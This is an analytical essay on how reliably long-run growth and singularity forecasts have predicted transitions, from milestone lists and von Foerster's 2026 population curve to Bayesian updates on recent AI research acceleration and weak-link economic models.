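On the fitted curve, the pace of change becomes infinite in 2029. The curve explains 99.9% of the variation (R² = 0.999). A list of events that the physicist Alexander Panov drew up separately gives 2027. Korotayev interprets the date as the point after which change will probably start to slow, and does not expect it to become infinitely fast.

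The agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because the way people remember history would produce the same curve. Suppose an author lists one important event from 8,000 years ago, one from 4,000, one from 2,000, one from 1,000 and so on. The gap after each event is half its age, so the rate is 2 divided by the number of years before the present. This is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, with the date of writing in place of 2029. Two authors who write at about the same time and remember the past this way will get nearly the same date, even if they work independently.

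Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, collected the data behind Kurzweil's list. In an afterthought to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he writes that if events lose importance in people's minds as they recede, that alone would be enough to explain the crowding of recent milestones. He recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and wonders whether people a thousand years from now will know what either of them was.

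Population and output figures, which don't depend on anyone's choice of events, show faster growth since industrialisation, so that growth is not an illusion of this kind. The bias is much more serious for lists of milestones, where the dates are the only data.

### How one list was made

*The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) also describes how unreliable the sources were. It says that Kurzweil took his data from two of Modis's own articles, which used fourteen sets of milestones. Modis had supplied the dates missing from one set and guessed another himself, and the other twelve had heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of the sets as another set and presented all fifteen as independent sources.

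To get from these sets to a single list, Modis pooled all 302 milestones, looked for clusters of dates and treated each of the 28 clusters as one event. He then defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Assuming that all 28 were equally important, he calculated the change each one brought as

change = constant / years until the next milestone

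This formula calculates the amount of change as the reciprocal of the gap between dates, so any list of events with shrinking gaps will show accelerating change, whatever effect those events had on the world.

The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. An exponential curve fitted to Modis's 28 milestones predicts the next one in 2009 and the one after it in 2015, with a new milestone every six days by 2022. The bell-shaped curve he prefers, in which change eventually slows, predicts the next two in 2033 and 2078 when fitted to the same milestones.

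Modis has since changed the list. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. It moves fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years before 2000, so fire now comes before the first *Homo sapiens* instead of after. It also combines agriculture and the first cities, which were separate milestones about 8,000 years apart, into one. AI is dated to 2023, and the next cluster on the curve falls around 2050, probably with advances in bioengineering and quantum computing.

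In an earlier update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis wrote that the exponential curve implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. That conclusion depends on his judgement of what counts as a milestone, and someone who counted smartphones or an earlier advance in AI could have reached a different one. Modis accepts that choosing milestones is subjective, and says he checked his choices against lists by Nobel laureates and other well-regarded sources.

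Even a well-chosen milestone does not have to involve faster growth. One of those laureates, the biochemist Paul Boyer, added two future events to his list. In the first, human activity devastates other species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear.

### Choosing events in hindsight

Hanson's list avoids some of these problems because he fits his modes to a series of output estimates instead of judging which events were important. But he too chose the number of modes after seeing the data, and then looked for patterns among them. Besides the similar durations and speed-ups, *The Great Cycle Rule*, a later post on his blog, notes that each transition took much less time than the previous doubling time. It argues that we would be crazy not to notice such patterns, even though we must be unsure of them.

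That is reasonable, but as with the choice of clock, anyone who compares enough properties of a few modes will find some that are similar by chance. The patterns would be better evidence if someone had predicted them before looking at the data.

Better records of recent events cause another bias. Philippon has yearly American data from 1890, so he can find a break that made productivity growth a few times faster and date it to within a few years. An equally large change before 1 CE could be missing from the sparse early estimates. The gaps between listed breaks can therefore shrink towards the present even if breaks have always been equally common.

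Lists of transitions also leave out periods of growth that might have become transitions but didn't. Europe's population grew strongly in the centuries after 1000, but plague killed a large share of it in the fourteenth century. This growth may be what Meyer's upswing of 1100 refers to. If it had continued uninterrupted into industrialisation, historians might now date the industrial transition to 1100.

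Leaving out booms that faded does not affect an estimate of how many transitions occur per doubling of world product, because those booms were not transitions. It matters a great deal to someone asking whether a fast-growing industry today will transform the economy. A list containing only farming and industry would give a success rate of 100%, so a historical estimate would need to include all the industries that once grew as fast. Hanson notes that such sectors almost always slow down.

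Finally, an author who already believes that history is accelerating will tend to choose events that show it. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil's trends amounted to joining up an arbitrary selection of dots. A close fit between the curve and the events doesn't answer this objection, because the author chose both together.

### Fixing the rule beforehand

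One remedy is to state a rule before making the list. The rule might count every time the growth rate of world product rose at least tenfold and stayed that high while world product doubled several times. This would exclude most of Kurzweil's milestones. It would also exclude Philippon's break of 1930, because the percentage growth rate soon fell back.

The chance of another transition depends on how large a speed-up must be to count as one. The three economic speed-ups in Hanson's four-term fit are about 274-fold, 15-fold and 4-fold. A threefold threshold counts all three and gives a 40% chance of another transition within five doublings. A tenfold threshold counts two and gives 29%, and a twentyfold threshold counts only farming and gives 16%. These estimates don't conflict, because each is the chance of a different event. A forecaster who reports the 40% should say that it includes speed-ups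 as small as threefold.

Anyone who now chooses a threshold for what counts as a transition already knows that farming and industry were large, and would probably reject a threshold that excluded either. The choice can be independent only of future events. Writing the threshold down today would at least prevent people from arguing, twenty years from now, about whether a transition had occurred.

### Letting a test choose the dates

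Another remedy is to let a statistical procedure find the breaks. A change-point test fits a series with a single average. It then tries every date for a jump to a new average, keeps the date that reduces the errors most, and checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Philippon applied a version developed by the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron to the yearly gains in American productivity since 1890. The test found one break, in 1933, and strongly rejected the hypothesis of no break.

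This is much better evidence than a historian's impression, and the date fits other research on the period. But the researcher still has to decide which quantity to test. Jones and colleagues estimate the trend in the same American series as both a yearly amount and a percentage. The yearly amount more than triples and stays high, while the percentage rises only from about 1.5% to 2% and then declines from the 1970s. A transition as defined for world product has to show up in the percentage, and there the 1930s are a passing episode rather than the clear break seen in the yearly amount.

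The test also needs regular data of similar quality throughout. For years before 1890, Philippon estimates productivity from British income per head, assuming that hours worked per person and the share of income going to capital did not change. He calls these assumptions heroic. Cottage industry spread through the English countryside after 1650, and people may have worked longer hours as a result. If so, the earliest break partly reflects more work instead of better technology.

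A test that allows only for jumps will fit a series of jumps even to a gradual acceleration, and the figures for the distant past are too poor to show which occurred. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman concedes it is not obvious that "fancy math gives us more insight than hand-wavy verbal debate".

Change-point tests are weakest at the end of a series, where a forecaster most needs them. Jones and colleagues repeated their estimates using only the data available up to each year. Neither of their models predicted the shift of the 1930s, and the estimated yearly gain did not reach its new level until about 1950. Jones and colleagues also cite earlier research that found ordinary booms and recessions made changes in American productivity growth in the 1970s and 1990s hard to recognise at the time. A break that began in the past decade or two could therefore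 be missing from every list.

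## How the methods have done when tested

A curve that fits the past can still forecast badly. Researchers can test one by refitting it without the latest data and checking how well it predicts them, or by waiting until the date of a published forecast and comparing it with what happened. They have done both with models of long-run growth, but only a few times.

### The twentieth century as seen from 1900

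Hanson refitted both his models to the data up to 1900 and used them to forecast how much world product would grow by 2000. The last row of the table is a simple benchmark that assumes world product kept growing as fast as it did between 1850 and 1900, when it roughly tripled in De Long's series.

| Forecast made from data to 1900 | Growth, 1900 to 2000 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 37-fold | 3.7% |
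| Sum of exponentials | 35-fold | 3.6% |
| CES model | 22-fold | 3.1% |
| Same growth as 1850 to 1900 | 9-fold | 2.3% |

Both models easily beat the benchmark. The CES model, which Hanson prefers, fell short mainly because it dated industry's dominance to around 2060, 40 years later than the fit to all the data did. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed. Hanson concludes that the models predict timing less reliably than growth rates.

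This was a fairly easy test. In the full four-term fit, the 15-year industrial mode becomes the largest in 1903, so by 1900 it already made up about two fifths of output, and the forecast only required extending it. Hanson also chose the number of terms after seeing the whole series. Since no new mode took over after 1903, the test can't show how well either model predicts one.

### Forecasting industry from farming

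A harder test, which Hanson's tables allow in rough form, is to forecast the industrial transition using only the earlier ones. In the CES fit, the farming economy doubled every 909 years, and the two earlier transitions sped up growth by factors of about 158 and 239 (2^7.3 and 2^7.9). Dividing 909 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 5.8 or 3.8 years. That is close to the 6.3 years of the fitted industrial mode, but the actual economy has taken 15 to 19 years to double.

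The same exercise with the sum of exponentials predicts a doubling time of 3 to 6 years, but the next mode in that fit doubled every 58 years. This model did better in the test from 1900 but does much worse here.

The predicted dates are further off. Farming lasted 7.6 doublings, each of which took nine centuries. A forecast that it would last as many doublings as foraging, 8.9, would have put the arrival of industry about 1,200 years too late. A forecast of 16 doublings, as in the growth of animal brains, would have put it about 7,600 years too late.

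Even this version of the test makes the method look better than it should, because Hanson estimated all the modes together, using data from after industrialisation. It also isn't independent evidence, because it restates the observation that three fitted speed-ups are similar.

### A forecast that kept moving

Hanson's forecast changed several times before anyone could test it. The table starts with his June 1998 announcement, followed by his April 2000 message, the May 2000 paper and his December 2000 abstract.

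| Version | Next doubling time | When the new mode might begin |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
| April 2000 | weeks | within a century |
| May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | within a century |
| December 2000 | days | within a century |

The whole May 2000 range lies below the June 1998 range. Much of the change came from Hanson's preference for the CES model, since the sum of exponentials still gave 0.05 to 4 years in May 2000. The 1998 range therefore left out a large source of uncertainty, the choice of model. The deadline also moved from about 2048 to about 2100.

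The May paper lists ten sample dates for the next transition. Three of them, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when Hanson published them, so they are not failed predictions. The other seven are 2032, 2066, 2067, 2072, 2075, 2120 and 2162.

None of the predicted dates has arrived since publication, and if nothing happens in 2032, six will remain. The kind of transition Hanson describes would be easy to recognise. In his illustration, the economy grows by a larger factor in the six years after the first noticeable change than in the two million years before it.

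### Predicting each observation from earlier ones

Roodman tested his model of continuous acceleration more systematically. For each estimate of world product, he fitted the model only to the earlier estimates and simulated 10,000 histories up to that estimate's date. He then recorded the share that ended below the actual figure. The simulations also varied the model's parameters to allow for errors in estimating them.

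The fitting often fails for the earliest dates because they have too few points before them, and it becomes stable only around 1500. From then on, the percentages show the same pattern as his check on the whole series, but more sharply. World product was surprisingly high during the first century of industrialisation and has been surprisingly low since 1960.

Roodman also ran two formal checks on versions of the model fitted to the whole series. If the model is right, the percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and neighbouring ones should be unrelated. With annual data after 1950, the model fails both checks. With one figure per decade, it passes the first, but Roodman warns that this may only be because a smaller sample makes failures harder to detect.

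The writer Magnus Vinding argues that the recent misfit looks minor only because people measure it in years. The period since 1960 is about 0.5% of the time since 10,000 BCE, but Vinding counts two or three doublings of world product in which growth has not followed the model. That is between an eighth and a fifth of the roughly 15.5 doublings since 10,000 BCE.

This is a fair criticism, because growth in Roodman's model depends on the size of the economy and not on the date. Vinding thinks a curve in which the growth rate peaks around 1960 and then declines would fit considerably better. But Vinding proposed that curve after seeing the slowdown, and it has not been tested.

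### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known test of accelerating growth ended three weeks before this December. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* that put infinite population at Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering two thousand years. *Science* readers could check it with a calculator of the day, since the formula is short. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* gives the fitted values, which make the population in billions

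179 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exact day, 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains this in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and adds that the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way.

As the day approached, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The next table compares the curve with the actual mid-year population. The first four actual figures come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the last comes from Yakovenko.

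| Year | Actual population (billions) | 1960 curve (billions) | Actual growth per year since previous row | Growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | – | – |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 54 | 1.2% | 9.0% |

For three decades the curve looked accurate, even cautious. It beat most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (bdnews24.com, 2026). In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (Umpleby, *Papers on World Population*).

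The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. That is roughly when the curve overtook the actual population. The growth rates had diverged in the 1970s, when actual growth was already slowing but the curve's growth kept speeding up. The totals stayed close for so long because the population had started out ahead of the curve. Anyone who checked only the totals in 1987 would have judged the forecast a success, although the actual growth rate had peaked nearly two decades earlier.

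Von Foerster and his students calculated that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Napoleon to within 30, and they themselves to within about ten. These margins describe how closely the curve fitted past data and don't account for changes in how people behave. Cohen says the forecast failed because people chose to have fewer children. The fitted margin runs until 2032, but to reach infinity by then, the population would now have to be growing by about 18% a year, and it is growing by about 1%.

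The three may not have meant their forecast entirely seriously. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. In Rocha's view, its larger point was that extrapolation fails for systems that can regulate themselves. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reads it as an argument for deliberately lowering the birth rate. Von Foerster's paper called for halving the birth rate, and bdnews24.com reports that the global rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

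The forecast therefore depended on growth continuing as before, which did not happen. The forecasts based on growth modes and on Roodman's curve depend on similar conditions.

### Other dates for infinity

Later researchers fitted similar curves and got very different dates.

| Curve | Data up to | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and students, population | 1958 | 2026 |
| Hanson's comparison curve, world product | 2000 | 2004 |
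| Johansen and Sornette, population and economic data | 2000 | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman, using De Long's world product | 2000 | 2022 (median) |
| Roodman, using his own series | 2000 | 2031 (median) |
| Roodman, using his own series | 2019 | 2047 (median) |

Three of these dates have passed. The four forecasts that use data up to 2000 range from 2004 to 2062, although they describe much the same history. Hanson included the curve only as a rival to his own models, and it fitted badly, with an average error of 10% compared with under 2% for his models.

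Johansen and Sornette found that many critical dates fitted their data almost equally well. Fitting a simple curve gave 2078 for population and about 2067 for two American stock indices. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches, and got 2052. That date is still ahead, but the simple population curve has already overestimated growth. It implies that the population doubled between 1999 and 2023, when it rose by about a third.

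A curve that doesn't go to infinity can also fail. Yakovenko's curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030, but the United Nations already puts the population at about 8.3 billion. This doesn't quite refute the forecast, because Yakovenko fitted the curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

### Forecasts decades ahead in other fields

Researchers have scored few forecasts made decades ahead, because they have to wait so long for the outcomes. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Philip Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

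Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked 100 innovations that in 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000. But about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, and Albright attributes their higher accuracy to steady trends in those fields.

Even when a trend is steady, a forecaster can go wrong by assuming the wrong kind of growth. Philippon finds that assuming productivity rises by the same amount each year gives useful long-term forecasts, while assuming it rises by the same percentage does not.

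Hanson's test from 1900 fits this pattern, since the sum of exponentials did well by extending growth that was already under way. Forecasting the next transition is harder because it has not yet begun.

### How much a few tests can show

Some methods pass their tests because almost any result would count as a pass. Under Erdil's constant-rate model, for example, a forecaster who knew only that foraging had lasted 8.9 doublings would have given farming an 80% chance of lasting between 1 and 80 doublings. Farming lasted about 7.5. Given the lengths of both foraging and farming, the model's 80% range for industry is 0.9 to 35 doublings, and industry has reached about 10 so far.

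Passing two tests would be weak evidence for a method even if its ranges were narrower. A method whose 80% ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time passes two independent tests 64% of the time, while one whose ranges contain it only half the time still passes both 25% of the time. Two passes are therefore only about 2.6 times as likely with the first method as with the second. It would take seven passes in a row for that ratio to exceed 20, and there have been fewer than seven transitions.

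The two families of models also differ in how soon events could count against them. Erdil's model gives an 86% chance of no transition within two doublings, or about 38 years at the present pace. Roodman's model, as Davidson uses it, gives only about a 10% chance that the world economy won't grow by more than 30% in any year before 2065. If growth is still ordinary by then, that will be strong evidence against Roodman's model but hardly any against Erdil's.

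## Combining the historical base rate with evidence about the present

The only information about the present that the waiting-time models use is how long the industrial era has lasted so far. A forecaster in December 2026 also knows how fast the world economy is growing, what AI systems can do and how quickly companies are adding computing power. The forecaster can use Bayes' rule to combine this evidence with a historical base rate.

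### Updating in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 14% is the same as odds of 0.14/0.86, or about 1 to 6. Updating then takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, however striking it is.

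Erdil's hypothesis is that a transition will come within two doublings of world product, or by about the mid-2060s at the present pace. Under his constant-rate model, the chance of this is 14%. To raise that to 50%, evidence about the present would have to be about six times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

Writing in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Erdil judged that the evidence fell far short. He was responding to the Bio Anchors forecast, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power to train an AI system comparable to a human brain. It gave a 50% chance of AI that transforms the economy by 2055. Erdil thought the world of 2022 looked most like one two to five doublings away from a transition. That is evidence against a transition in the very distant future, but it hardly favours one within two doublings over one within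 five.

He was cautious mainly because such forecasts depend on two steps. A large enough AI model has to match human performance on difficult tasks, and that performance then has to transform the world economy. Most of what has changed since 2022 concerns the first step.

World product has grown by about a fifth of a doubling since Erdil wrote, which lowers the 14% prior by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

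### Whether a weak prior should give way

The reader who disputed that industry was a separate break also disputed this use of the prior. He argued that the record contains so little information about the waits between transitions that detailed observations of AI could easily outweigh it.

The transition rates compatible with the historical record imply anything from a 2% to a 34% chance of a transition within two doublings. To reach even odds, a forecaster who starts at 2% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 50, compared with about 2 for a starting point of 34%.

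The 14% is already an average over the possible rates, so a forecaster who accepts it can't discount it further for being uncertain. Raising it to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of six, whether the 14% comes from two past transitions or two thousand. That isn't very demanding, since three independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each were a little under twice as probable with a transition near as without one.

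### How early a transition would show in growth figures

World output has been growing by roughly 3% a year, slower than the 3.7% average between 2000 and 2019. This counts against a near transition, but how strongly depends on how long before a transition the first signs would appear.

Erdil's upper limit for this warning, half of the old mode's doubling time, is high compared with past transitions. In Hanson's fit, farming took about 5,000 years to become dominant, or 2% of the foragers' doubling time. Erdil dates the industrial transition from the early seventeenth century to the end of the Napoleonic Wars, about 200 years, or 22% of the farmers' doubling time. Today's doubling time is 19 years, so the same fractions would be five months and four years.

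Suppose signs of a transition appear half a doubling time, or 9.5 years, before it begins, and that a transition within two doublings is equally likely to begin at any point in those 38 years. If such a transition is coming, there is a one in four chance that signs are already visible. Steady growth therefore has a 75% probability if a transition is coming in that period and close to 100% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.75, which lowers the probability of a transition within two doublings from 14% to 11%. With a four-year warning, the probability falls only to 13%.

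Steady growth is stronger evidence against a transition in the next few years than against a later one. If the signs of a transition always appeared four years ahead, we would already see them for any transition due before the end of 2030.

The leading region can give an earlier warning than world totals. Growth estimates for 1476 to 1781 imply that British output was already doubling about every 116 years, compared with nine centuries for farming economies in general. Anyone with those figures could have noticed something unusual long before industry changed the world total, but only if they knew to look at Britain. Erdil points out that in 1400 industry wasn't growing especially fast compared with anything else. He thinks AI research is the only serious candidate today for a sector that could grow fast enough, for long enough, to take over the economy.

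### Evidence from AI

AI computing capacity is growing far faster than the economy. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold over one recent year.

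Hanson's account of a new growth mode requires a sector that doubles every nine months while the economy takes 19 years to double. Computing has looked like that for decades. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. That is about 27 doublings, or one every two years, and American growth stayed near 2% throughout. Fast growth in computing is therefore nearly as probable without a transition as with one, so by itself it warrants a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1.

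Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is more informative, because it bears on whether AI progress can speed itself up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the work that the company's researchers give to agents. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

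Some of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents also performed unevenly, succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement, although they said an agent had helped produce key insights for the company's newest model.

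METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

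Commentators draw opposite conclusions from these reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that popular benchmark extrapolations overstate the length of the tasks that agents complete inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

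Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust the most extreme dates, but it matters less for a horizon of 38 years. Agents that do half of the tasks that take a researcher two to four hours would have been a surprise in early 2022, even without further extrapolation.

The use of AI is spreading as well. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. But firms also adopted electricity and computers widely without a hundredfold speed-up in world growth. Adoption would be much stronger evidence if output were rising with it.

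### How AI could restore the old feedback

Davidson argues that AI able to replace human workers would restore the feedback loop that ended when richer people began having fewer children, because an economy can turn extra output directly into more AI systems, which then produce more ideas. He expects this loop to make growth accelerate, as the old one did.

At present, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are too few workers to run them all. In most of the models that economists built to explain steady modern growth, doubling the number of machines would double output if machines could do all the work.

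Suppose such an economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and owns capital worth 2.5 years of output. Its capital grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year, and output grows with it. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, capital is worth only 1.25 years of output and grows by 11% a year. Another doubling raises the growth rate to 27%. Technology only has to improve about fourfold for growth to approach 30% a year, the level Davidson calls explosive.

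In 2021 he thought explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. He considered the objection that no part of the economy was growing explosively, which is weaker now, at least if computing capacity counts as output. He also discussed the possibility that a few tasks would be hard to automate and would hold back everything else. Economists have since focused their criticism on this possibility.

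### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that output requires many different tasks and that none can fully replace another. It combines the tasks using the constant-elasticity formula that Hanson used for growth modes, with the power a equal to (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. When σ is below 1, the power a is negative, and total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task, however abundant the others become. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links and set σ to 0.3.

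The formula gives a simple answer to an extreme case. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The next table applies this to software, to all cognitive work (assumed to be a third of the economy), and to 95% of the economy.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
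|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.06-fold |
| All cognitive work (33%) | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |

At their preferred value of the elasticity σ, perfect automation of all cognitive work would make the economy only about a fifth larger. Spread over ten years, that would add less than two percentage points to annual growth. At σ = 0.75, the same automation would more than triple output, so the argument depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy with advanced AI.

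Jones and Tonetti then let automation continue over time. In their model, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. If machines improve relative to workers by 3.6% a year, as in American private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve relative to workers by 9.5% a year, as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

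Erdil treats sustained growth above 10% a year as roughly equivalent to a transition, so the second case would bring one within his two doublings. The paper is therefore weaker evidence against a near transition than its title suggests. It shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether AI will automate the whole economy at the pace of the computer industry or at the usual pace.

Recent growth fits the slower simulation better. The faster one starts at 4.2% a year, a rate American incomes have not come close to sustaining this decade. But in the slower simulation, a future in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for 75 years as one in which they never do, so ordinary growth today isn't evidence for either future over the other.

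The numbers are also unsettled. The economists asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call heroic. If the true rate was half as high, the 3.6% falls to 0.1%. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), projected incomes 19% higher in 2060 instead of 13%. In a later version, growth in the fastest case reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

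The blogger behind Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He or she thinks general-purpose robots will match human workers around the end of this decade, and that the remaining weak links will then be things like energy, which don't depend on the supply of people. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia at night.

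Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds little in the model that is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, so companies can't direct research at the bottlenecks, although they would have strong reasons to. It also has no separate stock of digital workers that grows with investment, and Davidson's argument relies on that link.

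These objections show how weak links could stop holding back growth, but nobody has yet shown that this is happening. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these links. The AI companies' figures mostly cover software and research, where AI was always likely to advance first, and provide little information about building sites and hospitals.

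Economists surveyed before 2021 were even more sceptical. Davidson reports that every expert in the most recent survey he could find thought it 90% likely that growth in income per head would average under 5% a year until 2100. But the survey did not mention AI or ask about extreme outcomes, and the experts rated their own expertise at six out of ten.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something to the ones before it. Computing capacity, research agents and daily use all reflect one AI boom. If a forecaster gives OpenAI's report a ratio of 3 and METR's assessment another 3, the 14% becomes 59%. But if both reports mostly show that AI now does useful research, a single ratio of 3 is more accurate and gives 33%.

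A prior can already include some of the evidence about the present. Davidson's 15% chance of AGI by 2036, for example, assumes fast growth in computing power, so a forecaster who raises it because computing power has grown fast counts the same fact twice. People can also double count by choosing a reference class because AI looks promising. Someone who would have accepted 14% in 2015, but now prefers a class that gives 30% because of recent AI models, has already updated on those models. If they then apply a likelihood ratio of 3 for the same models, they get 56%, instead of the 33% they would have reached from 14%.

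Double counting can also make the estimated probability of a transition too low. Erdil treats the Bio Anchors forecast as a measure of how well the evidence fits each possible date, then combines it with his historical prior. If the Bio Anchors probabilities are already lower because transitions are rare, his method counts that rarity twice.

A safer procedure is to set the prior using only what someone could have known before the AI boom, then treat the boom as one piece of evidence.

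### The same evidence with three priors

Suppose that AI agents as capable as today's had an 80% chance of existing by late 2026 if AI is going to cause a transition within two doublings. Erdil gives AI a 65% chance of being the cause of any transition in the next century or so, because something nobody can yet foresee might cause it instead. In that case, assume that progress in AI is no more probable than with no transition near. If x is the chance of such capable agents without a near transition, the likelihood ratio is

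(0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35x) / x = 0.52/x + 0.35

The table applies this to three priors. Erdil's Pareto version gives roughly the 5% prior, and 30% is near the top of the range consistent with the historical record.

| Chance of such AI without a near transition (x) | Likelihood ratio | From 5% | From 14% | From 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 5% | 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 7% | 18% | 37% |
| 20% | 3.0 | 13% | 32% | 56% |
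| 9% | 6.1 | 24% | 50% | 72% |

The first row suits someone who accepts the slower case of Jones and Tonetti, in which AI can master research and software without growth changing much before 2075. The last row meets Erdil's standard. It requires believing that AI this capable would have been very unlikely by 2026 unless a transition was on its way, which is hard to defend after half a century in which computers improved enormously without a similar improvement in growth. An x between 20% and 50% seems more reasonable, and it raises the 14% to between 18% and 32%. Allowing for the lack of any acceleration in world output lowers that range to between 15% and 26% if the warning would be as long as half a doubling time.

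More evidence of this kind won't necessarily bring forecasters closer to agreement. The odds of a forecaster who starts at 30% are eight times those of one who starts at 5%, and this remains true in every row because both are multiplied by the same ratio. The gap between their probabilities grows from 25 percentage points at the start to 48 in the last row.
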